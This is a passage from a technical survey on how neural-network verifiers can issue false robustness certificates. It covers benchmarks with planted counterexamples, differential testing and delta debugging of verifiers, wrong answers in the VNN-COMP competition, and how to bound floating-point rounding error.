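|---|---|
| 1 | 0 on every network |
| 10 | 0 on every network |
| 100 | 3.6 to 8.0 |
| 300 | 5.8 to 10.0 |

After 5,000 epochs, the networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks than they had used in training. They ran projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient towards a wrong prediction and moves back into the ball whenever it leaves, from 1,000 random starts with 5,000 steps each. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They discarded a planted counterexample if any of these attacks found a counterexample in its ball. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, with at least seven in 22 of the 26 networks.

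The attacks fail because the misclassified regions are tiny. In one of the pooling networks, with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point was about 2.6 × 10^−4. A cube that extends this far in every direction fills roughly 10^−82 of the ball. The misclassified region may be larger than the cube, but random sampling has practically no chance of finding it.

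### Which certificates were false

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on the states of neurons and once splitting the input region. They also tested PyRAT and the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. Three of the verifiers issued false certificates, on five of the networks:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN (neurons / input) | NeuralSAT (neurons / input) | Marabou 2023 |
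|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, radius 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

Tanh is a smooth activation function, and a vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Rounding is unlikely to explain these certificates, because the training aims for a lead of 0.01 at the planted points, about 100,000 times the size of the errors that Jia and Rinard exploited.

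The pooling rule in auto_LiRPA caused all the false certificates from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The library's developers used the test cases to fix it, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. The α,β-CROWN developers deserve some credit, because Huan Zhang, one of their leaders, also worked on SoundnessBench.

Marabou's results look more like a general failure. Its 2023 version certified 39 of the 40 transformer inputs, which included inputs with and without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified none. Marabou had also given false verdicts on a different vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition.

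The 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates, but this is weak evidence that it was sound. It could not read the transformers, and on the tanh networks it certified none of the inputs, with or without planted counterexamples. With no certificates to check, the tests could not reveal whether the tanh bug was still present. PyRAT's lack of false certificates on the pooling networks is weak evidence for the same reason.

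Unlike the attacks used for filtering, a complete verifier would find every planted counterexample if it had enough time, but in practice it usually reached the time limit first. On most architectures, the verifiers found no more than a quarter of them, although some found more than half on the networks with sigmoid activations.

Zhou and colleagues also put artificial bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see whether the benchmark would reveal them. One bug shrank the perturbation ball and all the intermediate bounds by the same percentage. The other randomly discarded a share of the new branches at each step of the search. They tried these on the four convolutional networks, with input splitting:

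| Artificial bug | Size at which the first false certificate appeared |
|---|---|
| Shrinking the ball and the bounds | 26–50% |
| Discarding new branches | 38–45% |

They take this as evidence that the benchmark works, and it did detect large bugs. But a bug has to be large to be detected. The planted points lie within 2% of the radius from the edge, so shrinking the ball by 3% already excludes them, and any certificate for the original ball is then false. The verifiers presumably still ran out of time before they could issue one. Each split turns one branch into two, so a bug probably has to drop nearly half the new branches to stop the search from growing. A real bug that dropped one branch in ten could easily pass this test.

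The benchmark also covers only nine architectures, so it cannot reveal a bug in an operation that none of them uses. The 2025 competition used a narrower version, which has fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU, and operations that rearrange values, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In the original study, no verifier issued a false certificate for a network with only these operations. The competition's description also states that every instance has a counterexample, so developers know in advance that "proved" is always the wrong answer.

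Other researchers use different methods to construct test problems with known answers. Troxell and colleagues build provably robust networks, which can expose false alarms but not false certificates. ReluSplitter, presented in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, generates problems of adjustable difficulty whose answers can be checked.

### Comparing verifiers automatically

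Differential testing runs several programs on the same problem and looks for disagreement, so it does not need a known answer. Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, combined it with fuzzing, which automatically generates many unusual test cases. They started with a small digit classifier and a robustness property, and repeatedly changed one or the other. Their changes to the network included adding noise to weights, swapping neurons and reversing the sign of a neuron's input to its activation function. They changed the property by altering its constants, for example by raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.15.

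After each change, DeepGalaxy ran the verifiers Marabou, ERAN and Neurify and reported a possible bug if one of them crashed or disagreed with the others. A round took about 40 seconds on average. Xie and Zhang found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of theirs and fixed one, while the other three were still unconfirmed. The five bugs include crashes, and Xie and Zhang do not report how many led to false certificates. Disagreements need a manual check, because an incomplete verifier such as ERAN may fail to prove a true property without having a bug.

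Differential testing can miss a bug if the verifiers share the faulty code. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on all ten false certificates for the pooling networks because both relied on auto_LiRPA, so comparing them would have made the certificates look more trustworthy. Marabou certified nothing on those networks, so comparing against it would not have helped much, though it might have exposed the bug by finding a counterexample.

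Fuzzing has been used for longer on general SMT solvers, which some network verifiers depend on. *Once4All* (2025) used language models to write programs that generate test formulas, and the developers of three solvers confirmed 43 of the bugs it found. Most were crashes, but four were soundness bugs. Three of the bugs in Z3, one of the most widely used solvers, had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

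### Shrinking a failing case

Once developers know that a verifier has failed, they still have to find the fault, which is difficult if the failing network has thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) adapts delta debugging, which repeatedly simplifies a failing input while checking that the program still fails. The tool takes a network, a property, the faulty verifier and a second verifier that gives the right answer. It simplifies the network a little and runs both verifiers again. If they still disagree, it keeps the smaller network. Otherwise, it tries a different simplification. If the faulty verifier returns invalid counterexamples, the tool doesn't need a second verifier, because running the network on them exposes the error.

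The most effective simplification removes ReLUs. DelBugV runs the network on the counterexample that one of the verifiers returned and notes which neurons are active. It then replaces each active ReLU in a layer with its input and each inactive one with zero. This makes the layer linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one.

Suppose a faulty verifier certifies the two-neuron network at x = 0.2 with radius 0.9, and the other verifier returns the counterexample x = 1.1. At that point h1 is active and h2 is inactive. Fixing the neurons in these states gives a simpler network without ReLUs, whose margin is 1 − x instead of 1 − h1 − h2 and is still −0.1 at x = 1.1. If the faulty verifier also certifies this network, its treatment of ReLU probably did not cause the error.

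DelBugV can also convert convolutional layers to fully connected ones and merge them in the same way. When it can't remove any more layers, it merges pairs of neurons. If both neurons are active or both inactive at the counterexample, it averages their incoming weights and adjusts the outgoing ones to keep the next layer's values similar. If only one is active, it deletes the inactive one. The best of five orders for merging pairs succeeded in 75.9% of attempted merges, compared with 37.2% for an arbitrary order.

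Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. Eleven of the networks came from the ACAS Xu benchmark. DelBugV removed 96.8% of the neurons on average, and at least 95% in every case. One network shrank from 1,306 neurons to 11. In six of the 13 cases, only the input and output layers remained, with no activation function. A verifier that still gets such a problem wrong is failing on linear algebra or something simpler, such as reading the file.

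Simplifying the network carries a small risk of triggering a different bug, or of making the reliable verifier fail instead of the faulty one. Elsaleh and Katz consider the second outcome unlikely because each step changes the network only locally, and they suggest using several reference verifiers to reduce the risk. Their experiment measured how much the networks shrank but did not test whether developers then found the faults faster. The method also requires that someone has already noticed the failure.

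### Testing and proving the bounds

Checking a verifier's intermediate bounds gives many more chances to catch an error than checking only its final verdict. If the verifier bounds a neuron's value between 0 and 0.1 for every input in the ball, a single run on one of those inputs that gives a value of 0.5 proves the bound wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe a verifier, ACT, that compares sampled runs with computed bounds in this way, using a method that Liu and Sui published in 2026.

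This can reveal a bug even when the verdict is correct. An example is the earlier program that does not swap the ends of an interval when it multiplies by a negative weight. In the two-neuron network, at x = −0.5 with radius 0.4, −x' lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The program takes 0.1 as the upper limit for h2 and reports a margin of at least 0.9. The true minimum margin is 0.1, so the network is robust and no test based on counterexamples could reveal the mistake. But running the network at the centre of the ball gives h2 = 0.5, which is above the computed upper limit.

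Sampling works best when a bound is badly wrong. If the bound is only slightly too tight, a sample has to come very close to the worst case to violate it, which is rare in a ball with hundreds of dimensions. A violation as small as 10^−7 might also come from rounding in the sampled run. If a verifier computes correct bounds for every branch but then drops one of the branches, checking the remaining bounds would not reveal the error.

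*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that tries to prove that a bounding rule is sound for all networks up to a certain size, instead of testing it on particular networks. ProveSound represents a network's weights and values with symbols instead of specific numbers, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the rule can ever produce bounds that exclude a possible value. If the solver proves that this is impossible, the rule is sound for all networks of those sizes.

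*ConstraintFlow* (2024), which introduced a language for writing such rules, tested the approach with random mistakes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, a maximum with a minimum, or a lower bound with an upper one. The checker detected unsound rules for every type of operation tested, usually in less than a second for the basic ones. The size limit was 2,048 neurons in the previous layer for fully connected layers, but only 10 for max pooling, which takes the largest value in each window.

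Automatic checking also makes it less risky to let language models write the rules. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a system that sends each candidate rule to ProveSound. If the rule is unsound, the system uses counterexamples to calculate how far the rule is from being sound.

These proofs depend on the SMT solver, which can also have soundness bugs. They cover only the rule as written for the checker, and the verifier may run separate code. Such a check might have missed the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, because the rule for bounding an average can be correct even if the code averages the wrong values.

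## Wrong answers in the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested whole verifiers against each other every year since 2020, so it can expose errors in their code as well as in the rules the code implements. The organisers run every entrant on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost, and publish the number of wrong answers. The main track in 2026 had 13 entrants and 3,373 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit.

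### What a wrong answer costs

An entrant receives 10 points for a correct "proved" or "violated" and loses 150 for a wrong one. An answer of "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), reports that the organisers raised the penalty to 150 that year. It has not changed since. If the organisers knew every answer, guessing "proved" would raise an entrant's expected score only when the guess had more than a 150/160 (93.75%) chance of being right.

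The organisers usually don't know the correct answer to a problem. When two entrants disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the input violates the property, every answer of "proved" for that problem counts as wrong. Otherwise, the claim of a violation counts as wrong.

A false "proved" is therefore penalized only if some entrant finds a counterexample. Otherwise it scores 10 points, like a true one. If entrants find counterexamples to only half of the false properties, guessing "proved" breaks even on average at 87.5% confidence. On a problem where no entrant can find a counterexample, the guess always scores 10 points.

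The way the organisers combine scores also limits how much an entrant loses from wrong answers. In each benchmark (a set of related problems), the best entrant gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, with negative totals counted as zero. In 2026 the verifier NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on one benchmark and 8 on another, so it scored zero on both, but it still finished fourth of 13. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have gained about 140 points and come third.

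### The vision-transformer benchmark

One benchmark shows how a false proof can go unpenalized. For the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed 200 robustness problems on two small vision transformers. The team had removed images that simple bound propagation could certify and images for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. Any remaining counterexamples were therefore hard to find.

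Marabou, which came second that year, was unsound on this benchmark. The rival α,β-CROWN team discovered this; the scoring did not reveal it. Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi. The transformers multiply computed values by each other and apply softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. On such problems, Gurobi could report that the constraints had no solution even where counterexamples were expected, and Marabou would treat this as a proof.

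A year later, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) repeated the note about this error in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* and wrote that Marabou's developers were still working on it. Marabou did not enter the transformer benchmark in 2024.

The 2026 competition included the benchmark again, and the benchmark's proposers warned that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The verifier Act returned "proved" on all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. Nobody submitted a valid counterexample, so Act received the top score of 2,000 points.

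Act's answers could all be true, since a strong attack had failed on the images and Act checks its bounds against sampled runs. But Act was much weaker on other image benchmarks. On one with larger networks and 100 classes, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. At least 77 of Act's transformer certificates are for properties that α,β-CROWN could not prove, and given the Marabou case, they deserve a separate check.

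That 100-class benchmark gives better evidence of soundness because its proposers, again the α,β-CROWN team, deliberately kept problems with known counterexamples, which made up about 18% of the total. Entrants found counterexamples for at least 33 of the 200 problems, and no entrant lost points for a wrong answer.

### The wrong answers of 2026

Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers for each entrant in the main track, but they combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. The last column below separates the two kinds of error as far as the individual results allow:

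| Entrant | "Proved", not refuted | Counterexamples accepted | Wrong answers | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | Failed counterexample |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | Unclear |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | Unclear |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | |
| N2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | |
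| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | Unclear |
| Act | 799 | 759 | 10 | 3 failed counterexamples, 7 unclear |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | Unclear |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | Unclear |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | Almost certainly failed counterexamples |

Agate accounts for most of the wrong answers. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers accepted none of them, which is consistent with this explanation.

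Three of Act's wrong answers were on properties that other entrants proved, so Act must have claimed violations that it could not demonstrate. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on a problem for which nobody had an accepted answer. The organisers could not have penalised a "proved" there without a valid counterexample, so α,β-CROWN must also have claimed a violation that it could not demonstrate.

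The remaining 176 answers could be either kind, and 140 of them come from one benchmark. The benchmark has 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers there and nnenum gave 54.

A stricter check of counterexamples, introduced in 2026, may explain some of these. If a property limits an input to at most 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, which is just over the limit. A counterexample containing this number would have passed under the old tolerance but fails the new check. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so its developers may not have adapted it to the new check. This explanation is a guess, and some of the 176 may well be false proofs.

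A low number of wrong answers does not show that a verifier is sound. SobolBox does not attempt a proof. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if those it finds stay within the permitted range. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but 204 of them went unrefuted. SobolBox gave 115 such answers without a penalty on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a benchmark in which three other entrants decided every problem. NNV includes a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, and the scoring treats its answers the same as proofs.

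The best verifiers' wrong answers are the hardest to detect. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than any other entrant, so its rivals could rarely produce one that it had missed. The lack of refutations is therefore weaker evidence that its 1,982 proofs are correct than it would be for an average entrant's proofs.

### Tolerances and contradictory verdicts

Until 2025 the organisers allowed a counterexample to fall outside the stated limits by up to a small fixed tolerance, because entrants and the checking program round differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property can hold everywhere in the stated region but fail just outside it.

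The two-neuron network with margin 1 − |x| gives an example when x = 0.2, the radius is 0.79995, and the tolerance is 10^−4. The largest permitted input is 0.99995, where the margin is 0.00005, so "proved" is correct. The input 1.00005 is within the tolerance and has a margin of −0.00005, so "violated" also counts as correct.

In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input on a CPU using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and refutes any "proved" result for the same problem. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10^−4, the entrant still gets full points, but the counterexample does not refute any "proved" results.

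The organisers would now reject 1.00005 as an input. An entrant could instead submit 0.99995, where the margin is only 0.00005 above zero, and both contradictory verdicts would still earn points. But this near miss can no longer make a correct proof count as wrong.

This seems to have happened in a benchmark of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, in the competition's second track. α,β-CROWN decided all 50, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each had 17 counterexamples accepted, so at least one from each tool must be for a property that α,β-CROWN claimed to have proved. None of the three received a penalty. The most likely explanation is the tolerance on outputs, in which case the points do not show which tool was right.

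The new rule also determines which rounding failures count. Some of Jia and Rinard's counterexamples work with only one implementation of convolution. If such an input gives a slightly positive margin in ONNX Runtime on a CPU, the certificate stands, even though it is false on a machine that uses the other implementation. Conversely, a verifier that is correct in exact arithmetic could lose 150 points if ONNX Runtime rounds a tiny positive margin down to zero.

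Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded. They write that standardizing the software makes borderline decisions reproducible but "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity". Reproducibility is also limited because the check runs on the type of machine each entrant chose, and Schlögl and colleagues got different outputs on different processors.

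### Problems with planted answers

Known answers would remove the need for a rival to find the counterexample. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 problems on two networks and, unlike the 2025 version, mixes true properties with false ones:

| Entrant | "Proved", not refuted | Counterexamples accepted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
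| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

NeuralSAT's eight wrong answers were all on problems with a confirmed counterexample, so they may be false proofs, but they could also be counterexamples that failed the check.

The α,β-CROWN team also proposed these problems, and knows better than anyone how the counterexamples are hidden. This could help explain why α,β-CROWN found 45 of them within a time limit of about 150 seconds per problem, while verifiers in the original study usually found no more than a quarter. But inside knowledge isn't necessary to do well, because Vibecheck, developed at another university, found 39. Vibecheck also finished ahead of α,β-CROWN on the benchmark because of the penalty for α,β-CROWN's one failed counterexample.

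The mixture of true and false properties is also a weaker test of soundness than it appears. α,β-CROWN typically proved the true properties in under a second but took 20 seconds or more to find counterexamples, so an unsound verifier could do well by answering "proved" only on the obviously easy problems.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed a different benchmark with known answers, built from 100 logic formulas with true-or-false variables. Each formula is encoded as a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true. Every input in a counterexample must be 0 or 1, because any other value pushes a second output above zero, which the property forbids. Half of the formulas can be made true.

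SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers here and CORA gave one, all on problems that have counterexamples. SuperSimple first runs an ordinary gradient attack, which could easily stop near 0 or 1 without reaching either value. It then tries to prove the property with bound propagation. Either step could have caused its errors.

The organisers could have judged the results on this benchmark from the known answers alone, but Ladner and colleagues say future competitions could explore using them. That would at least penalise a false proof when no entrant finds the counterexample.

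### Problems that tools read differently

The competition can only compare answers if all entrants interpret each problem the same way. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not guarantee this because each team had written its own parser.

A parser that misreads one inequality sign can reverse the verdict. In the two-neuron network at x = 0.2 with radius 0.8, the margin is exactly zero at x' = 1, so the property "every margin is positive" is false. The file describes a counterexample as an input with margin ≤ 0. If a parser treats "≤" as "<", no input qualifies, and the verifier can correctly prove that no margin is negative but wrongly report that the original property holds. Parsers still differed in how they handled inequalities in 2026, when Agate's home-made parser could not handle strict ones.

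VNN-LIB 1.0 also could not express some properties, and some teams got around this by changing the network. In a benchmark for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the property compares the network's output with a formula that depends on the input. The proposers added connections that copy the input to the output, and another layer that evaluates the formula. For a benchmark on electrical power grids, the proposers built the sines and cosines from the property into the network. A certificate then applies to the extended network, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust that the additions are correct.

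Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. It can also express nonlinear formulas and properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. Every benchmark in the main track in 2026 had a 2.0 version, but tools fell back to the 1.0 file when they could not handle something in it, so the old ambiguities could still affect the results. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year, though this will not fix properties that are stated wrongly.

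### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck, which finished second in both tracks in 2026, was largely the work of an AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several known methods, including bound propagation and MILP, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they think may be new.

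Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 in the main track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, a project with many contributors that has won every year since at least 2023. Vibecheck decided 3,108 problems in that track and 232 of 245 in the second, without a penalty. Its two developers also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that finished eleventh with 58 wrong answers.

This is good evidence that an AI-written verifier need not be less reliable than others, but weaker evidence that Vibecheck is sound. Many of the benchmarks come from earlier years and have published results, so its developers could have found and fixed every disagreement with the known answers. An error that affects only an unusual kind of layer would survive this process, as the pooling bug in the hand-written auto_LiRPA did for years.

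If an AI can write a competitive verifier in two months, a user who doubts a certificate could commission a second verifier that shares no code with the first. The two might still depend on the same solver, as Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN do when they call Gurobi. Ladner and colleagues suggest a more demanding remedy as a longer-term goal, requiring competition entrants to supply a proof with every "proved" result.

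## Verifiers that bound the rounding error

Requiring a proof with every verdict would expose many bugs, but a proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact does not cover rounding in the deployed network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. A few other tools compute how far rounding can move the network's output, and issue a certificate only if the margin is large enough to allow for it. These tools must also account for rounding in their own calculations.

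### Outward rounding

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors by producing intervals that always contain the exact answer. Processors that follow IEEE 754, the floating-point standard, let a program choose whether results round up or down. A verifier rounds the lower endpoint of each sum down and the upper endpoint up. To multiply two intervals, it computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest, rounded down, and the largest, rounded up.

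The technique is older than neural network verification. Miné used it in 2004, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, to prove that programs such as avionics software never overflow or divide by zero. A program can change its rounding mode while it runs, and compilers of the time could use a more precise format than the programmer had specified for part of a calculation. Intervals with outward rounding cover every rounding mode, because no mode gives a result below the one rounded down or above the one rounded up. They also cover a program that computes more precisely than the analysis but, as Miné warned, they do not cover a program that computes less precisely.

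Intervals are often too loose to prove anything, because they don't capture relations between variables. In Miné's example, a program limits how fast a signal can change. The program's output always stays between −128 and 128, but interval analysis widens the range by 16 in each direction on every pass through its loop. After enough passes, the analysis reports an overflow that cannot happen.

### Rounding terms in linear bounds

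Linear bounds keep track of such relations. However, an analysis that uses them has to regroup and cancel terms, and the laws of algebra that allow this do not hold in floating point. Miné's solution is to replace each floating-point operation with the exact operation plus an explicit error term. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed sum of x and y becomes

x + y + e, where |e| ≤ 2^−23 · (|x| + |y|) + 2^−149.

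The first part of the error bound covers ordinary rounding in any mode, and the second covers results very close to zero. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes the outcome as a nondeterministic program over the real numbers, in which each operation may return any value its error term allows. The analysis can then use ordinary algebra, but it must still compute the coefficients of its linear functions on a computer, so it stores each one as an interval and rounds outward.

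A group at ETH Zurich brought this approach to neural networks with the verifiers DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, describes how DeepPoly gives each neuron lower and upper linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons, along with lower and upper constant bounds. To find the constants, DeepPoly starts with the neuron's linear bounds and replaces each earlier neuron with its own linear bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. It then computes the largest and smallest values over the perturbation ball. Many terms cancel during the substitution, which makes the bounds tight.

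*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presented GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly stores every coefficient as an interval and rounds every operation outward. To account for rounding in the network's own computation, it also moves each term of a sum to the next representable number in the unfavourable direction. Standard BLAS libraries don't support these operations, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own matrix multiplication. These precautions double the memory and more than double the number of floating-point operations.

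GPUPoly shows that a verifier can guard against rounding error and still be fast and precise. It could prove robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. On a normally trained digit classifier with 3,010 neurons, it certified 7,291 of the 9,844 correctly classified images at radius 8/255. A faster GPU tool that ignored rounding certified none of them, because its bounds were looser for reasons unrelated to rounding.

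A user still has to check which number format the certificate covers. Murray found that the standard front end always gives GPUPoly 64-bit weights and inputs. According to the developers, the certificate then applies to a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic. Anyone who keeps the default settings of both GPUPoly and PyTorch or TensorFlow therefore gets a certificate for a different network from the one they run.

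Rounding terms also work in MILP encodings. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, model the network's floating-point arithmetic with intervals of real numbers and then encode the resulting network exactly. In an encoding of this kind, the equation z = w·x + b for a neuron's input becomes two inequalities,

w·x + b − e ≤ z ≤ w·x + b + e,

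where e is a limit on the neuron's rounding error. The solver then has to consider every value of z that rounding could produce. Yang and colleagues report that their tool, FMIPVerify, is significantly better than MIPVerify at verifying floating-point networks. According to Murray, they tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks an order of magnitude smaller than those in Murray's own experiments. The inequalities also do nothing about rounding inside the MILP solver, which needs safe bounds or exact arithmetic as well.

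### An error bound for every summation order

Most of a layer's rounding error comes from dot products. A neuron with n inputs computes w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n. Numerical analysts derive the standard bound on this sum's rounding error by counting how many roundings can affect each term.

One rounding multiplies a result by 1 + δ, where δ is between −u and u. The term w_i·x_i goes through one rounding when the computer multiplies, and another each time the computer adds something to a sum that contains this term. There are only n − 1 additions, so no term goes through more than n roundings. By the end, each term has at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Their product differs from 1 by at most

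γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1,

so the computed dot product differs from the exact one by at most

γ_n · (|w_1·x_1| + … + |w_n·x_n|).

The bound holds only if nothing overflows. Products very close to zero add an absolute error of at most about n · 2^−150 in 32-bit arithmetic, which rarely matters. The formula uses absolute values because two large terms of opposite sign can cancel while their rounding errors do not.

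An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 32-bit arithmetic γ_784 is about 4.67 × 10^−5. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10, the neuron's error is at most about 0.0005. The actual error is usually much smaller, because upward and downward roundings partly cancel.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In the 16-bit format with u = 2^−11, n·u is 1.5 and γ_3072 is about 3.48, so the error bound is about 3.48 times the sum of the absolute values of the products. Even if every product is positive and the exact result is S, the bound allows a computed result anywhere from −2.48·S to 4.48·S, so it doesn't guarantee even the correct sign. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format with only 8 bits of precision, γ_784 is already about 20.

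The derivation does not depend on the order of the additions, because regrouping the sum changes how many roundings a term goes through but never raises the number above n. The order can still change the computed result. For example, the exact sum of 2^24, 512 ones and −2^24 is 512. A computer that starts with 2^24 and adds the ones individually in 32-bit arithmetic loses every one to rounding, and gets 0 after subtracting 2^24. If it first sums the ones in groups of three, each group adds 4 to the total instead of 3 because of rounding. The two leftover ones add exactly 2, and the final result is 682.

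The sum has 514 terms and no multiplications, so each term goes through at most 513 roundings. The absolute values of the terms add up to about 2^25, and γ_513 times this total is about 1,026. The bound therefore allows any result from −514 to 1,538, which includes 0, 512 and 682. Interval arithmetic that cancels the two large numbers first would give [512, 512] and exclude the wrong results, 0 and 682.

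Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly's bounds contain every result possible under any rounding mode and order of execution. Murray accepts this claim, but the same sum suggests that it is too strong. Suppose that GPUPoly runs in 32-bit arithmetic, moves each of the 514 terms outward by one representable number, and cancels the two large terms first. Its bounds would then be roughly 509 and 515, which exclude 0. Moving each term outward by one step, or even a few, cannot make up for 512 separate losses. This agrees with the proof by Szász and colleagues that interval arithmetic and its variants are not practically sound.

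A bound based on γ_n holds for CPUs and GPUs with any number of cores, and for GPU programs whose order of addition depends on timing. It also covers the results that trigger order-sensitive backdoors. A bound computed for 32-bit arithmetic is also valid for the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, because u is smaller there.

However, the bound assumes that the computer calculates the products w_i·x_i and adds them up, which Winograd convolution does not do. Jia and Rinard compared the first-layer outputs of their MNIST network across implementations. The direct methods differed from each other by less than 10^−6, while Winograd differed from them by up to several times 10^−4. The first layer's 4 × 4 filters have only 16 products per output, and γ_16 is about 10^−6. The bound would therefore cover Winograd's error only if the absolute values of the products added up to several hundred, which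 is unlikely for pixels between 0 and 1. Convolution by fast Fourier transform would also need a separate analysis.

The bound also does not cover a program in which a compiler has merged some constants, or a chip that accumulates sums in a less precise format than the one used in the analysis.

### Subtracting the error from the margin

On its own, the Lipschitz check requires only that each margin exceed L_j · ε. Murray uses the dot-product bound to calculate how much to subtract from the margin before this comparison.

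The method tracks two numbers through the layers, and both have to hold for every input in the ball. The first, r, limits the length of the vector of exact values that a layer passes on. The second, D, limits the distance between that vector and the one the running network computes. At the input, r is ‖x‖ + ε. D is 0, because the network receives its input as a floating-point number and has not rounded anything yet. For a layer with weights W, biases b, n inputs and ReLU activations, the new values are

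r_new = ‖W‖ · r + ‖b‖,

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖) · D + κ·‖|W|‖ · r + u·‖b‖,

plus a tiny term for results near zero. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, and |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The factor κ is (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, which is the dot-product factor with one extra rounding for adding the bias. The first part of D_new is the deviation that the layer inherits and may stretch. The rest is the rounding error that the layer adds, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles.

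These formulas are valid only if no number overflows, so Murray checks this before calculating each D_new. The running network's vector has a length of at most r + D, so the absolute values of the products in a neuron's dot product add up to at most ‖w‖ · (r + D), where w is the neuron's row of weights. The method increases this bound by the possible rounding error, adds the largest bias, and requires the result to be below the largest number in the format. Each product must also stay below that number. The check for a layer uses only the previous layer's D, so the argument is not circular.

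The last step turns D into a limit E on the change in the margin. The two class scores round independently, so their errors may point in opposite directions, and E has to allow for both. The final condition is

margin_j(x) − L_j · ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0 for every competing class j.

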